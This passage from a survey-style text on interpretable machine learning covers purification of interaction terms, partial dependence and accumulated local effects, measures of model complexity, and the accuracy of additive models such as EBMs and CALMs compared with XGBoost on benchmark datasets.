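3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero, then move the average of each main effect into the constant.

The model's predictions stay the same because the procedure adds to one term whatever it subtracts from another. If a model has three-feature interactions, the procedure purifies those first and moves their excess into the two-feature interactions.

In the lift–balcony model, the interaction table starts with a 3 in the cell for flats with both and zeros elsewhere. If the features are independent, the row for flats with a lift averages 1.5. Moving this amount to the lift's main effect raises that effect from 2 to 3.5 and leaves −1.5 and +1.5 in the row. The columns now average −0.75 and +0.75, and subtracting these averages gives the same interaction as before. If 90 percent of flats have both features or neither, subtracting the column averages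 makes the row averages nonzero again. Each further round then removes about a third of the remaining imbalance. This is slower than in most of the paper's simulations with random tables, where nearly everything moved in the first pass. The open-source library InterpretML includes a function for this procedure.

Purification can change the effects substantially on real data. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees on California house prices. Before purification, the interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This by-product of the high prices around Los Angeles and San Francisco disappeared after purification. They also studied data on COMPAS, a system that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending and helps guide bail decisions. Many main effects read directly from boosted trees had the opposite sign to those in GAMs and in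 purified models. Someone checking the boosted trees for bias could have read the effects correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion.

Purification also led Lengerich and colleagues to reinterpret an earlier study by another group. That study had used several artificial datasets to test whether random forests can find interactions between genetic variants, and had reached a pessimistic conclusion. One dataset was supposed to contain only an interaction, and another an interaction plus two main effects. After purification, both datasets had main effects and equally strong interactions, but the main effects were three times as strong in the second. Lengerich and colleagues concluded that the forests could find interactions, and did so more readily when the features also had strong main effects.

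The procedure requires choosing weights for the cells. Lengerich and colleagues compared equal weights, the observed frequencies and a mixture of the two, and the resulting effects sometimes differed considerably. They consider the true distribution of the data the right choice, but this distribution is seldom known.

### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

Other methods, of which the partial dependence plot is the best known, average over the remaining features differently. To find the effect of the number of rooms, an analyst sets it to one for every flat in the data, averages the predictions, and repeats this for two rooms, three rooms and so on. Hiabu and colleagues built a complete decomposition on this idea, in which each main effect plus the constant equals the feature's partial dependence curve.

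An average over all flats can conceal an interaction. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of bicycle rentals, where the hour of the day has a different effect on working days than on other days. The average curve for the hour shows neither pattern properly. In a full decomposition, the interaction term contains the difference, but a person who looks only at the single-variable curves will miss it.

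Partial dependence also evaluates the model on flats that don't exist, such as one with six rooms in 30 square metres. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that predictions for such combinations may be arbitrary, because the model had little or no training data for them. They accept the method for studying how the model behaves outside its usual data.

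*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016), by Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu, introduced accumulated local effects (ALE), which avoid most of these impossible flats. To find the effect of size, the analyst divides the range of sizes into short intervals, such as 40 to 45 square metres. For each real flat in that interval, the model makes one prediction at 45 square metres and one at 40, while the flat's other features keep their actual values. The average difference between the two predictions is the local effect in that interval. Adding up the local effects from the smallest size upwards gives a curve, which the analyst shifts so that it averages zero. For interactions, Apley and Zhu subtract all the lower-order effects, one order at a time. Their terms also add up to the original function, and each pair term has no ALE main effect of its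 own.

A simulation by Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, shows the difference between partial dependence and ALE curves. They generated data with two nearly identical features and an outcome equal to x₁ + x₂² plus noise, and trained a small neural network on 200 examples, 50 times. The networks matched the true function where there were data and deviated from it elsewhere. The partial dependence curves reflected these deviations, whereas the ALE curves stayed close to the true effects.

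A drawback of ALE is that its curves don't always reproduce the straight lines in a linear model's formula, a finding by the statistician Ulrike Grömping that Köhler and colleagues cite. This can happen when the model contains a product of correlated features. For the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, with normally distributed features that have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3, the ALE curve for x₁ is x₁ + 0.3x₁² plus a constant. The squared term appears because x₂ tends to rise with x₁, so the curve for x₁ includes part of the product.

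### Does a model have one set of interactions?

This table shows the interaction in the lift–balcony model under four rules, for the data in which the two features agree 90 percent of the time:

| Rule | What it fixes | Flat with both | Flat with only a lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients as written | Interaction is zero unless the flat has both | 3 | 0 |
| Classical functional ANOVA, treating the features as independent | Interaction averages zero in each row and column, all cells weighted equally | 0.75 | −0.75 |
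| Hooker's version, or purification with observed frequencies | The same, with cells weighted by how common they are | 0.15 | −1.35 |
| Hiabu and colleagues | Main effect plus constant equals partial dependence | 1.35 | −0.15 |

All four splits describe the same model exactly, yet for a flat with both features, the largest interaction is 20 times the smallest. Reporting that an interaction is worth 1.35, or that it accounts for 2.4 percent of the variance, is therefore meaningless without naming the rule and the data. Lengerich and colleagues make the same point about the distribution of the data. Under every rule, a balcony raises the effect of a lift by 3, since this follows directly from the four predictions. If that number were zero, the interaction would not vary under any of the last three rules.

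A model can have interactions on one output scale and none on another. The score of the five-feature logistic regression for flat sales has no interactions, so a lift always adds 0.5 to it. But a lift raises the probability of a sale within a month from 50 to 62 percent for a flat with a score of 0, and only from about 5 to 8 percent for a flat with a score of −3. The lift's effect on the probability therefore depends on all the other features. Langbein and colleagues prove that the same happens in a standard survival model, which is additive on a logarithmic scale but has interactions once its output is converted to a survival probability, the form doctors and patients would normally want.

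Whether a model needs interactions also depends on the choice of features. A model that uses body mass index needs only one curve for it, but the same function has an interaction if its inputs are height and weight.

In *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, Liu and Hiabu (2026) question whether a model should be split into a sum at all. If a model multiplies ten curves, one for each feature, a person can understand it from ten plots. Written as a sum, the same model can have 1,023 terms, one for each feature and each possible interaction. They propose models that add up a few such products and require every factor to be positive, so that a larger factor always strengthens its product. For a single product, each feature's partial dependence curve has the same shape as its factor, so interactions don't hide the feature's effect. This works well for proportional effects, such as a 10 percent surcharge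 for a balcony. The advantage shrinks when there are many products, because a reader has to follow each feature through all of them.

### Keeping the number of terms manageable

A full decomposition of a model with ten features has 1,023 terms, which are too many for a person to read and take a lot of computation. Hiabu and colleagues reduce the computation by using the structure of tree ensembles. If one tree uses two features and another uses three different ones, an exact decomposition needs only 10 averages, compared with 31 for an arbitrary function of five features. For models without this structure, they consider the full calculation infeasible when there are many features.

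Maximum interpretation decomposition, which Asashiba and colleagues implemented in their software, instead fixes the highest order in advance. It chooses main effects and, if wanted, pairwise interactions so that their sum is as close as possible to the model's predictions. It also gives the share of the variation that the sum misses. For the lift–balcony model with main effects only, this share would be 11 percent with independent features and 2.4 percent with the dependent ones. In a test on a neural network with ten features, the sum of 10 main effects and 45 pairwise interactions missed 0.1 percent of the variation on the training data and 0.5 percent on new data. With 10,000 examples, one version of the calculation took 0.3 seconds for two features and 50 seconds for sixteen.

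Köhler and colleagues address a different shortcoming, which is that Hooker's rule allows the interaction of size and rooms to be correlated with the main effect of a third feature, such as the age of the building. The variances of the terms then don't add up to the model's variance, so the main effects as a group have no definite share of it. Under their rule, *stacked orthogonality*, the sum of all pair interactions must be uncorrelated with the sum of all simpler terms, and the same applies at every higher level, so each level has a definite share of the variance. In three simulations with ten correlated features, the main effects explained on average 51, 92 and 98 percent of the variance, and the pair interactions explained 41, 7 and 2 percent.

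Köhler, Rügamer and colleagues compute the terms by training a small neural network for each one, so that together the networks copy the model's predictions almost perfectly. They then move the overlap between terms down from the highest level to the lowest. They concede that this is practical only for a fairly small number of features, unless the user selects the effects of interest and combines the rest into one term. In the journal version (2025), they applied the method to a model of the biological condition of streams around Chesapeake Bay and judged the results plausible.

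These methods help people understand a black box, but they don't necessarily make it transparent. If the chosen terms miss part of the model, or a newly trained network replaces the model, the result is a post-hoc explanation with a measure of its error. The terms of a purified GAM, by contrast, still add up to every prediction. Developers can also avoid the problem by building a model from a few main effects and pairwise interactions.

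### Readable parts can still mislead

Lipton's warning about decomposability concerns weights that change because the model changes. In his example of flu risk and vaccination, adding or removing a feature produces a different model with a different weight, just as dropping size changed the weight on rooms. This differs from the lift–balcony example, where one model had several decompositions.

Some invented numbers show how the sign can change. Suppose that half of a population is old, and that the risk of catching flu is

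risk = 5% − 2% × (vaccinated) + 10% × (old)

Vaccination lowers the risk by two percentage points in both age groups. Suppose that 80 percent of old people are vaccinated, but only 20 percent of young people. The average risk is then 5 − 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 percent among the vaccinated and 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 percent among the unvaccinated. If a developer retrains the model without age, the weight on vaccination becomes +4 percentage points. Both models are linear, have readable features and are correct about the average risk in the groups they distinguish. But a reader who took the second weight as the effect of the vaccine would draw the dangerous conclusion that vaccination raises the risk.

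Functional ANOVA can't correct this, since it would show the +4 as the main effect of vaccination in the second model. Köhler and colleagues stress that a decomposition describes the model's predictions and doesn't show how well they match the outcome.

Hiabu and colleagues offer a partial remedy, designed to remove the influence of protected features such as gender or ethnicity. The developer trains the model with the feature included, decomposes it under their rule, and then deletes every term that contains the feature. In the flu model, this removes age but leaves the weight on vaccination at −2 percentage points, with a constant of 10 percent. They show that the shortened model estimates what would happen if someone set the remaining features from outside, provided that the deleted feature influences the others and not the reverse, and that no other common causes are missing. The remedy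 therefore requires data on age, and if nobody recorded it, nothing in the model shows that the weight on vaccination is misleading.

Constraints on the terms also cannot provide the understandable inputs that Lipton required. An analyst could purify the interaction between V17 and V112 in the estate agency's model with anonymized features and plot it as an exact heat map, but only the data supplier would know what the axes measure.

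## How is a model's complexity measured?

Most measures of complexity are counts of a model's parts. For a linear model, researchers usually count the weights that aren't zero. For a decision tree, they count nodes, end points or levels, and for a set of rules, they count the rules and the conditions in each. For example, the flat-price formula has two non-zero weights, and the tree for the same task has two decision nodes, three end points and two levels.

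Even these simple counts require a choice about which weights to treat as zero, because training can leave weights that are tiny but not exactly zero. Billa and colleagues treated every weight below 0.000001 in absolute value as zero. By this count, ordinary linear regression produced larger models than the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights and so pushes many of them to zero. Their regression on powers and products of features produced much larger models.

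*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* also lists the size of the weights as a measure of complexity. A developer could compute it as the sum of the weights' absolute values, but this sum depends on the units. If the developer measures a flat's floor area in square feet instead of square metres, the weight on floor area falls from 3,000 to about 279, although the model still has two non-zero weights and makes the same predictions.

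Billa and colleagues compared standard greedy training of decision trees with GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for an optimal small tree. The GOSDT trees had clearly fewer nodes and were almost as accurate, but took roughly a hundred times as long to train. A greedy tree can therefore be larger than its task requires.

### Total size and the work of one prediction

Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the computation needed for one prediction. For example, a full decision tree with ten levels has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 decision nodes but needs only ten comparisons per prediction. An eleventh level would roughly double the size of the tree but add only one comparison. In a linear model, both grow together because each prediction uses every non-zero weight.

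A tree with ten levels can also have only ten decision nodes, if one branch of every test leads straight to an end point. It then has 21 nodes in total, while a full tree of the same depth has 2,047. Depth alone doesn't distinguish the two, although most people could read the first in a minute and would not finish the second.

For rules, *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* measures global complexity by the number of rules and local complexity by the number of conditions in the rule that applies. The local count can understate the work involved, because rules in a set may overlap and vote on the outcome, so a person often has to check all of them to find which apply. In a tree, by contrast, the path leads to exactly one end point.

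### Counts that cross families

These measures can't show whether a tree with 20 nodes is simpler than a linear model with 20 weights. Billa and colleagues therefore compare counts only between models of the same family. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* that the number of features limits the size of a simple regression, while a tree can keep growing as its depth increases.

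Jo and colleagues wanted a number that would work for every family, and proposed *decision complexity*: the smallest number of parameters that a trained classifier needs to make a prediction for a new case. Their counting rules also work for models that predict prices. Applied to the invented models from earlier sections, they give these scores:

| Model | What counts | Decision complexity |
|---|---|---|
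| Flat-price formula | Features and the constant | 3 |
| Flat-price tree | Decision nodes and end points | 5 |
| Five-feature logistic regression | Features and the constant | 6 |
| Neural network with two inputs and two hidden units | Connections between units | 6 |
| Three boosted one-split trees | Nodes of all the trees | 9 |
| Full ten-level tree | Decision nodes and end points | 2,047 |
| k-nearest neighbours with 10,000 stored flats | Stored examples | 10,000 |

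The tie between the small network and the logistic regression supports Lipton's view that no model family is inherently interpretable. The full tree's score is harder to accept, because a new case passes through ten decision nodes and one end point, so by the definition the tree should score 11. Jo and colleagues count all the nodes, which measures the tree's total size instead. The units also differ between families. Each stored flat counts as one, although comparing it with a new flat on five features means reading five numbers.

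Jo and colleagues use the measure to try to quantify part of simulatability. They therefore based the rule for k-nearest neighbours on how a person would work through the decision, even though fast software can avoid comparing a new case with every stored example.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, measured the computation needed for one prediction more directly. Their *runtime operation count* is the number of operations a program performs when it runs the model on a given input. They rewrote a popular machine-learning library's prediction code for trees, logistic regression and neural networks in plain Python, and added a tracer that counted every arithmetic and logical operation.

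In the example tree, one input reaches an end point at the fifth level and needs 17 operations, and another reaches one at the tenth level and needs 32. The program performs three operations at each test (fetching a value, checking whether the node is an end point and choosing a branch) and two more at the end. The full ten-level tree therefore needs 32 operations for every input, while the tree with only ten decision nodes needs between 5 and 32.

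The operation count is defined for a model and a particular input, which suits someone checking a single decision, such as Slack and colleagues' example of a defence lawyer verifying a client's risk score. They proposed the count as a proxy for the effort of a person working in their head or with a calculator, but it includes some operations that only a computer needs. Six of the 17 check whether a node is an end point, which a person can see at once from a diagram of the tree. Multiplying two decimals also counts the same as making a comparison, although Slack and colleagues report arithmetic and logical operations separately.

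A count can also give harder operations more weight. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst, 2025) does this for formulas found by symbolic regression. Each number, feature, addition, subtraction and multiplication adds 1 point to the formula's complexity score. A division or a square adds 2, a sine or cosine 3, and a logarithm, exponential or square root 4.

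The flat-price formula contains three numbers, two features and four operators, so it scores 9. The formula 30,000 × √size scores 7. The weights are a convention among researchers, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that a buyer would find the square root easier to follow than the extra feature.

### Three measures for any model

All these counts depend on how the model is written. *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) derives its measures from the model's predictions instead, so they also work for a model available only through an online service. It splits the prediction function into a constant, one accumulated local effects (ALE) curve per feature, and a remainder that contains all the interactions. It then measures how many features the model uses, how complicated the curves are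 and how large the remainder is.

To find the *number of features used*, the procedure draws a sample of examples for each feature. In each example, it replaces the feature's value with a different one from the data and runs the model again. If any prediction changes, the feature counts as used.

The procedure can miss a feature that rarely affects the prediction, such as the number of rooms, which matters only for large flats in the flat-price tree. If one replacement in ten changes the prediction, a sample of 10 misses the feature 35 percent of the time, and a sample of 50 about 0.5 percent of the time. In a test on Boston house prices, the estimate for linear models always matched the number of non-zero weights. For trees, it was off by an average of 0.28 features with samples of 10, 0.02 with samples of 50, and zero with samples of 500.

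*Main effect complexity* is roughly the number of parameters needed to describe a typical curve. The calculation is:

1. Fit a straight line to the feature's ALE curve.
2. If the line explains less than 95 percent of the curve's variance, split the curve into two segments and fit a line to each. Keep adding segments, one break at a time, until the fit reaches 95 percent or the number of segments reaches a set maximum.
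3. Make segments flat wherever the fit stays good enough.
4. Add the number of segments to the number of sloping segments and subtract one.
5. Average the results over all features, giving more weight to curves with more variance.

A straight line scores 1. A curve with a single step also scores 1, because it has two segments and no slopes. A curve with two sloping segments scores 3. The score doesn't include the positions of the breaks, although a reader would need to know them.

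The 95 percent in step 2 comes from a tolerance of 0.05, which Molnar and colleagues used throughout. Judging by eye, they found values between 0.01 and 0.1 reasonable. With this tolerance, a nearly straight curve can score 1 even if an exact description would take dozens of parameters.

*Interaction strength* is the share of the model's behaviour that the curves miss:

interaction strength = Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f₀)²

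Here f(x) is the model's prediction, g(x) is the sum of the constant and the main effects, f₀ is the average prediction, and both sums run over the data. A value of 0 means the main effects reproduce the model perfectly.

In the lift–balcony model, this equals the interaction's share of the variance, so it depends on the data as well as on the model.

### Results on real data

Molnar and colleagues applied the measures to seven kinds of models on four datasets. The largest differences appeared on a sample of 2,000 superconducting materials with 81 features:

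| Model | Mean squared error | Features used | Main effect complexity | Interaction strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 337.4 | 81 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Linear regression with penalized weights | 351.1 | 50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Boosted GAM | 360.3 | 14 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Decision tree with two levels | 417.6 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| Decision tree | 325.0 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Support vector machine | 256.0 | 81 | 2.2 | 0.25 |
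| Random forest | 167.4 | 81 | 3.0 | 0.25 |

The random forest has half the error of the linear model. Molnar and colleagues conclude that models with more interactions describe this dataset better. The table only partly supports this, since the two-level tree has strong interactions but the largest error. The support vector machine has interactions as strong as the forest's, but its error is about 50 percent higher.

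On data about abalone, a shellfish, the support vector machine and the random forest both had an error of 4.6. The support vector machine had straighter curves (1.0 against 1.7) and weaker interactions (0.12 against 0.30), so Molnar and colleagues suggest that one might prefer it. Comparing the models by family would have missed this difference, because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classify neither as transparent at any level.

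For bicycle rentals, even the random forest had an interaction strength of only 0.06, and Molnar and colleagues judged that additive effects describe the data adequately. That judgment seems a little generous, because the support vector machine's error was 21 percent lower than that of the best additive model. Either its weak interactions or the different shape of its curves made a difference.

They also used the measures to search for models that predict the quality of 4,870 white wines on a scale from 0 to 10. They tried to reduce the prediction error and all three complexity measures at once. Such a search returns a set of Pareto-optimal models, which can't be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, favour this approach because people often can't say how much accuracy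 they would give up for simplicity until they see the alternatives.

The search found 27 models. The most accurate consisted of boosted trees with up to eight levels. It was off by 0.41 quality points on average, used 11 features, and had a main effect complexity of 4.2 and an interaction strength of 0.64. A support vector machine was off by 0.58 points and also used 11 features, but had a main effect complexity of 1 and an interaction strength of 0. A single decision tree was off by 0.59 points with only four features, a main effect complexity of 2, and an interaction strength of 0.2.

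The support vector machine's formula is a long sum of similarities to stored wines, and its decision complexity would be the number of wines in that sum. Yet its predictions are nearly the same as a linear model's, so 11 slopes and a constant would describe them well. Whether it is simpler than the tree depends on whether the user prefers linear effects or fewer features, and the three measures provide no way to weigh one against the other.

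### What the predictions don't show

Interaction strength combines interactions of every order into one number. Suppose that half of all flats have a lift, half have a balcony, and the two are independent. A model that predicts 1 for flats with exactly one of them and 0 for the rest has an interaction strength of 1, because neither feature has a main effect. A model that predicts 1 for flats with an odd number of ten such amenities and 0 for the rest also scores 1, although a table of its predictions needs 1,024 cells instead of four. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that ALE could provide separate measures for higher orders.

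The ten-amenity model also has a very short description, "predict 1 if the number is odd", but none of the three measures reflects this. They depend only on the predictions, so a model with a simple form can still score as complex. The two-level tree for superconductors has at most four end points, but its interaction strength is 0.22. On the abalone data, the two-level tree used a single feature, yet its main effect complexity of 3.0 was the highest of the seven models. A curve with four flat segments gets exactly this score.

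That tree also had an interaction strength of 0.02, which can't be real, because one feature has nothing to interact with. The error probably arises because the estimated ALE curve smooths the tree's sharp steps. Very small interaction strengths may therefore come from the estimation and not from the model.

A high score for a short tree is less of a flaw if the measures are used for their original purpose. Molnar and colleagues wanted to know how well plots and other post-hoc methods can summarize a model. In a simulation with 500 examples and four features, they trained a linear regression, a support vector machine and boosted trees. As interaction strength increased from one model to the next, the average curve for a feature described the model's behavior on individual examples less accurately. A plot of average curves is also a poor way to present a short tree, which people can read directly.

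Counts of parts have the opposite problem of changing even when the model's predictions do not. Merging the 500 one-split trees from the earlier example into five curves reduces the count from 1,500 nodes to at most 505 steps, while the measures of Molnar and colleagues stay the same.

### Counting interactions and changes of direction

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, also measured the function, but used shares instead of strengths. They compute the share of available features that the model uses, the share of feature pairs that interact, and the share of features whose effect is not monotone. An effect is monotone if raising the feature never lowers the prediction, or never raises it, whatever values the other features take. They included the third share because experts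 in some fields accept only models with monotone effects. In lending, for example, users often require an approval score to move in one direction with each variable.

Two features interact if the model does not equal any sum of one function that leaves out the first feature and another that leaves out the second. Schneider and colleagues also count indirect links. If size interacts with the number of rooms, and the number of rooms with the age of the building, they count size and age as a pair too. A model with five features has 10 possible pairs, so if it has only these two direct interactions, it scores 3/10 instead of 2/10. This rule makes models with long chains or higher-order interactions score worse.

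The lift–balcony model has one possible pair of features, and that pair interacts, so the share of interacting pairs is 1 however the two features are distributed. Unlike interaction strength, this measure does not depend on the data, but a barely noticeable interaction counts as much as a dominant one.

Monotonicity is difficult to test in a finished model. Schneider and colleagues therefore counted a feature's effect as monotone only if training had enforced it or the model's form guaranteed it, as in a linear model. They counted every feature in an explainable boosting machine as non-monotone, even if its curve rose steadily.

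Schneider and colleagues built the three shares into a search over boosted trees that also chose which features to use, which could interact and which had to be monotone. On 20 classification tasks, they compared the resulting models with four standard methods. In 46 percent of runs, the search found a model that was at least as good as the explainable boosting machine on accuracy and all three shares, and better on at least one. It did the same against random forests in 81 percent of runs and against penalized linear models in 30 percent. The rule for monotone effects helped the search, since the linear models were the only competitors that could also be credited with monotone effects. Schneider and colleagues also warn that a model with low shares can still be complex and isn't necessarily interpretable.

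### Complexity budgets

A developer can also limit a model's complexity before training. Billa and colleagues, for example, limited their trees to six levels. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, sets an explicit complexity budget for a logistic regression whose terms can be original features, patterns such as "larger than 80 square metres and built after 2000", or combinations of two features, such as their product or difference.

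The budget, K, limits how many terms the model may keep. The default setting allows up to K terms of each of the three kinds, or 3K in total. The strict setting allows only K terms across all kinds. With K = 50, the limits are 150 and 50 terms. Krishnamoorthy suggests that an organization set the budget according to how many terms its reviewers can check.

Krishnamoorthy compared this model with others by counting the units a reviewer would have to inspect. Across 40 datasets, the version with feature combinations had 120 terms on average. XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, had 1,708 end points, and explainable boosting machines had 3,273 cells in the tables that store their curves and interactions. The smaller models were slightly less accurate, ranking a random positive case above a random negative one 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 91.7 percent for XGBoost and 91.9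 percent for explainable boosting machines.

The ratio of 27 between 3,273 and 120 is a poor measure of how much harder the larger model is to read. A nearly straight curve that takes up 100 cells counts as 100 units here, but Molnar and colleagues would give it a main effect complexity of 1, and a reviewer would look at one plot. Krishnamoorthy concedes that the units are not equal across model families and calls the count an approximation.

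The same difficulty affects the comparison with RuleFit, which takes rules from an ensemble of trees and combines them in a linear model. RuleFit had nearly the same number of terms, 131 on average, but its rules typically contain three or four conditions, while Krishnamoorthy's patterns contain at most two. Limiting the total number of conditions would make the comparison fairer.

### Complexity as flexibility

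Statisticians often use "complexity" to mean the range of functions that a model could have learned. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, call this "model complexity" and distinguish it from "function complexity", which concerns the function that training produced. A polynomial with hundreds of terms is a flexible model, but if training sets all its weights to zero, the resulting function is as simple as possible. Someone reading a trained model cares about the function it learned and how that function is written.

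Allerbo and Schön note that no standard measure of complexity exists for all models, and propose one based on how similarly a model treats different inputs. They compute a similarity between −1 and 1 for each pair of inputs, then define complexity as 1 minus the average squared similarity. A model that treats all inputs alike can only produce a constant, and its complexity is 0.

For a decision tree, two examples have a similarity of 1 if they reach the same end point and 0 if they don't. The score is therefore the share of pairs that the tree separates. Suppose the flat-price tree was trained on 100 flats, of which 50 are small, 20 are large with more than four rooms, and 30 are large with four or fewer. The split by size alone separates about 51 percent of the pairs, and adding the split by rooms raises this to 63 percent. Allerbo and Schön prove that every further split increases the score,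 until each training example has its own end point and the score is 1.

For a tree, this score roughly agrees with a count of nodes. For k-nearest neighbours, it can be higher for a model that is easier for a person to simulate. With n stored examples, the score is 1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1). With 10,000 flats, a model that averages the prices of the 3 nearest flats scores 0.9998 and one that averages the nearest 5,000 scores 0.50, although a person can average three prices far more easily. If k is 10,000, the model predicts the same average price for every flat and scores 0. That score suits the function, which a single number could replace, but not the procedure, which requires a person to add up 10,000 prices.

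## How much accuracy does a decomposable model give up?

How much accuracy a decomposable model gives up depends mostly on the data. A model made of curves that people can plot is about as accurate as a large ensemble of boosted trees when the outcome is close to a sum of separate effects. If features interact strongly, its error can be more than twice the ensemble's, and developers have to add interactions to reduce it. In recent comparisons, the loss of accuracy is small on most classification tasks and larger on regression tasks, where the model predicts a number.

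### Fitting one curve per feature

A generalized additive model has the form

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

where each f is a curve for one feature and g is the link function. For prices, g usually changes nothing. For probabilities, it is the same conversion to a score that logistic regression uses.

Developers can fit the curves as smooth splines or as small neural networks, one per feature. They can also use boosting, with the features taking turns:

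1. Set the constant to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Compute the model's current error on each training example.
3. Fit a very small tree to these errors, using only one feature. Multiply the tree by a small learning rate and add it to that feature's curve.
4. Recompute the errors and do the same for the next feature. After the last feature, start again with the first, and continue for many rounds.

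Suppose the average flat costs 300,000 euros, and the first tree splits flats at 80 square metres, with larger flats costing 40,000 euros more than average and smaller ones 40,000 less. With a learning rate of 0.1, the curve for size rises by 4,000 euros above 80 square metres and falls by 4,000 below. The next tree uses the number of rooms. Because each step is small, fitting size first does not assign it all of the effect it shares with the number of rooms.

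### Adding pairs of features

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) fits its curves in this way and can then add interactions between pairs of features. Researchers call a GAM with such interactions a GA2M. The FAST algorithm estimates how much a table for each pair would reduce the errors that remain after fitting the curves. The EBM keeps the highest-ranked pairs, up to a number the developer chooses, and fits their tables by boosting on those errors.

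With 11 features there are 55 possible pairs, so selecting only some of them saves a reader a lot of work. But Schneider and colleagues point out that an EBM uses every feature, because it trains on each in turn, and that the many small steps often produce very irregular curves.

Krishnamoorthy suspects that FAST overlooks pairs whose features have almost no effect on their own. The reasoning is doubtful, because an interaction that the model's curves cannot express remains in the errors, which FAST searches. Krishnamoorthy's own tests also show little loss of accuracy. In an artificial dataset with two interactions hidden among 100 features, the EBM ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 96.0 percent for the method designed for such pairs and 88.1 percent for XGBoost, a boosted-tree library.

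Feature pairs make a model harder to read even when there are few of them. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of a GA2M that predicts bicycle rentals. The effect of the hour is spread over one curve and seven heat maps, so no single plot shows the whole effect. Changing the hour from 8 to 10 am on a working day lowers the prediction by 257 to 430 rentals in the middle 90 percent of cases, depending on the other features.

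### Switching curves by region

The same paper proposes conditionally additive local models (CALMs), which replace the heat maps with extra curves. In its model of bicycle rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am the contribution is +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. Training works as follows:

1. Train a black box, by default XGBoost, to find out where the interactions are.
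2. For each feature that interacts at least as strongly as the median feature, vary its value in many records while the rest of each record stays fixed. Each record gives a curve, and curves of different shapes are a sign of an interaction.
3. Grow a small tree that sorts the records into regions where the curves are more alike. The tree splits only on other features and has at most two levels by default, so a feature has at most four curves.
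4. Keep a tree only if it explains at least one more percentage point of the variance of the black box's predictions.
5. Discard the black box and fit the curves to the real data by boosting, using only the records in a curve's region to update it.

The result is a model in its own right, so its curves describe its predictions exactly. But the plot for one feature may not show the full effect of changing that feature. In the bicycle model, the temperature curve depends on whether it is before or after 6:30 am, so moving the hour from 6 to 7 also changes the contribution of temperature. A dotted line on the hour plot marks this hidden jump, and an arrow shows its direction.

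A CALM can use regions to represent the lift–balcony model, 1 + 2a + b + 3ab, in more than one way. It could give the lift a value of 2 in flats without a balcony and 5 in flats with one, and give the balcony a value of 1 everywhere. It could also give the balcony a value of 1 in flats without a lift and 4 in flats with one, and give the lift a value of 2 everywhere. The predictions are identical. One argument for CALM is that each feature's contribution can be read directly from the model, unlike in a GA2M. That is true of a trained model, but the contributions depend on which version training produced. For a flat with both amenities, the lift is worth 5 in the first version and 2 in the second.

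### Accuracy and complexity on 24 datasets

The CALM paper compares these models on 14 regression and 10 classification datasets. Each result is the average of five rounds of training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest. The settings were the same for every dataset. The selection below gives the root mean squared error for regression and the percentage of correct answers for classification. The GAM is an EBM without pairs.

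| Dataset | GAM | CALM | EBM with pairs | XGBoost | CALM's conditional interactions | EBM's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 100.2 | 62.4 | 54.8 | 39.4 | 4.6 | 10 |
| Airfoil noise (error) | 4.54 | 3.05 | 2.05 | 1.54 | 3.0 | 5 |
| Parkinson's motor score (error) | 4.11 | 2.12 | 2.57 | 1.44 | 10.6 | 18 |
| California house prices (error) | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 8 |
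| Skill Craft (error) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 18 |
| Customer churn (% correct) | 88.7 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 10.8 | 18 |
| Phoneme (% correct) | 82.7 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 5.4 | 5 |
| HELOC credit data (% correct) | 72.8 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 71.7 | 3.0 | 21 |

A conditional interaction is a feature together with another feature that decides which of its curves applies.

XGBoost clearly outperformed the plain GAM on 12 of the 14 regression datasets but only 5 of the 10 classification datasets. CALM was never worse than the GAM by more than the variation between rounds, and it typically closed about a third of the gap to XGBoost. The EBM with pairs did better than CALM on eight regression and three classification datasets and worse on one. By the paper's rule for wins and draws, applied to its published averages, XGBoost beat the EBM with pairs on nine regression datasets and lost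 on three, while in classification it won on two, lost on one and drew on seven.

The results for noisy data probably slightly overstate how well the readable models compare with XGBoost. XGBoost used 300 rounds of boosting on every dataset, whatever its size, so its lower scores on the Skill Craft and HELOC data may come from overfitting, which tuning could reduce.

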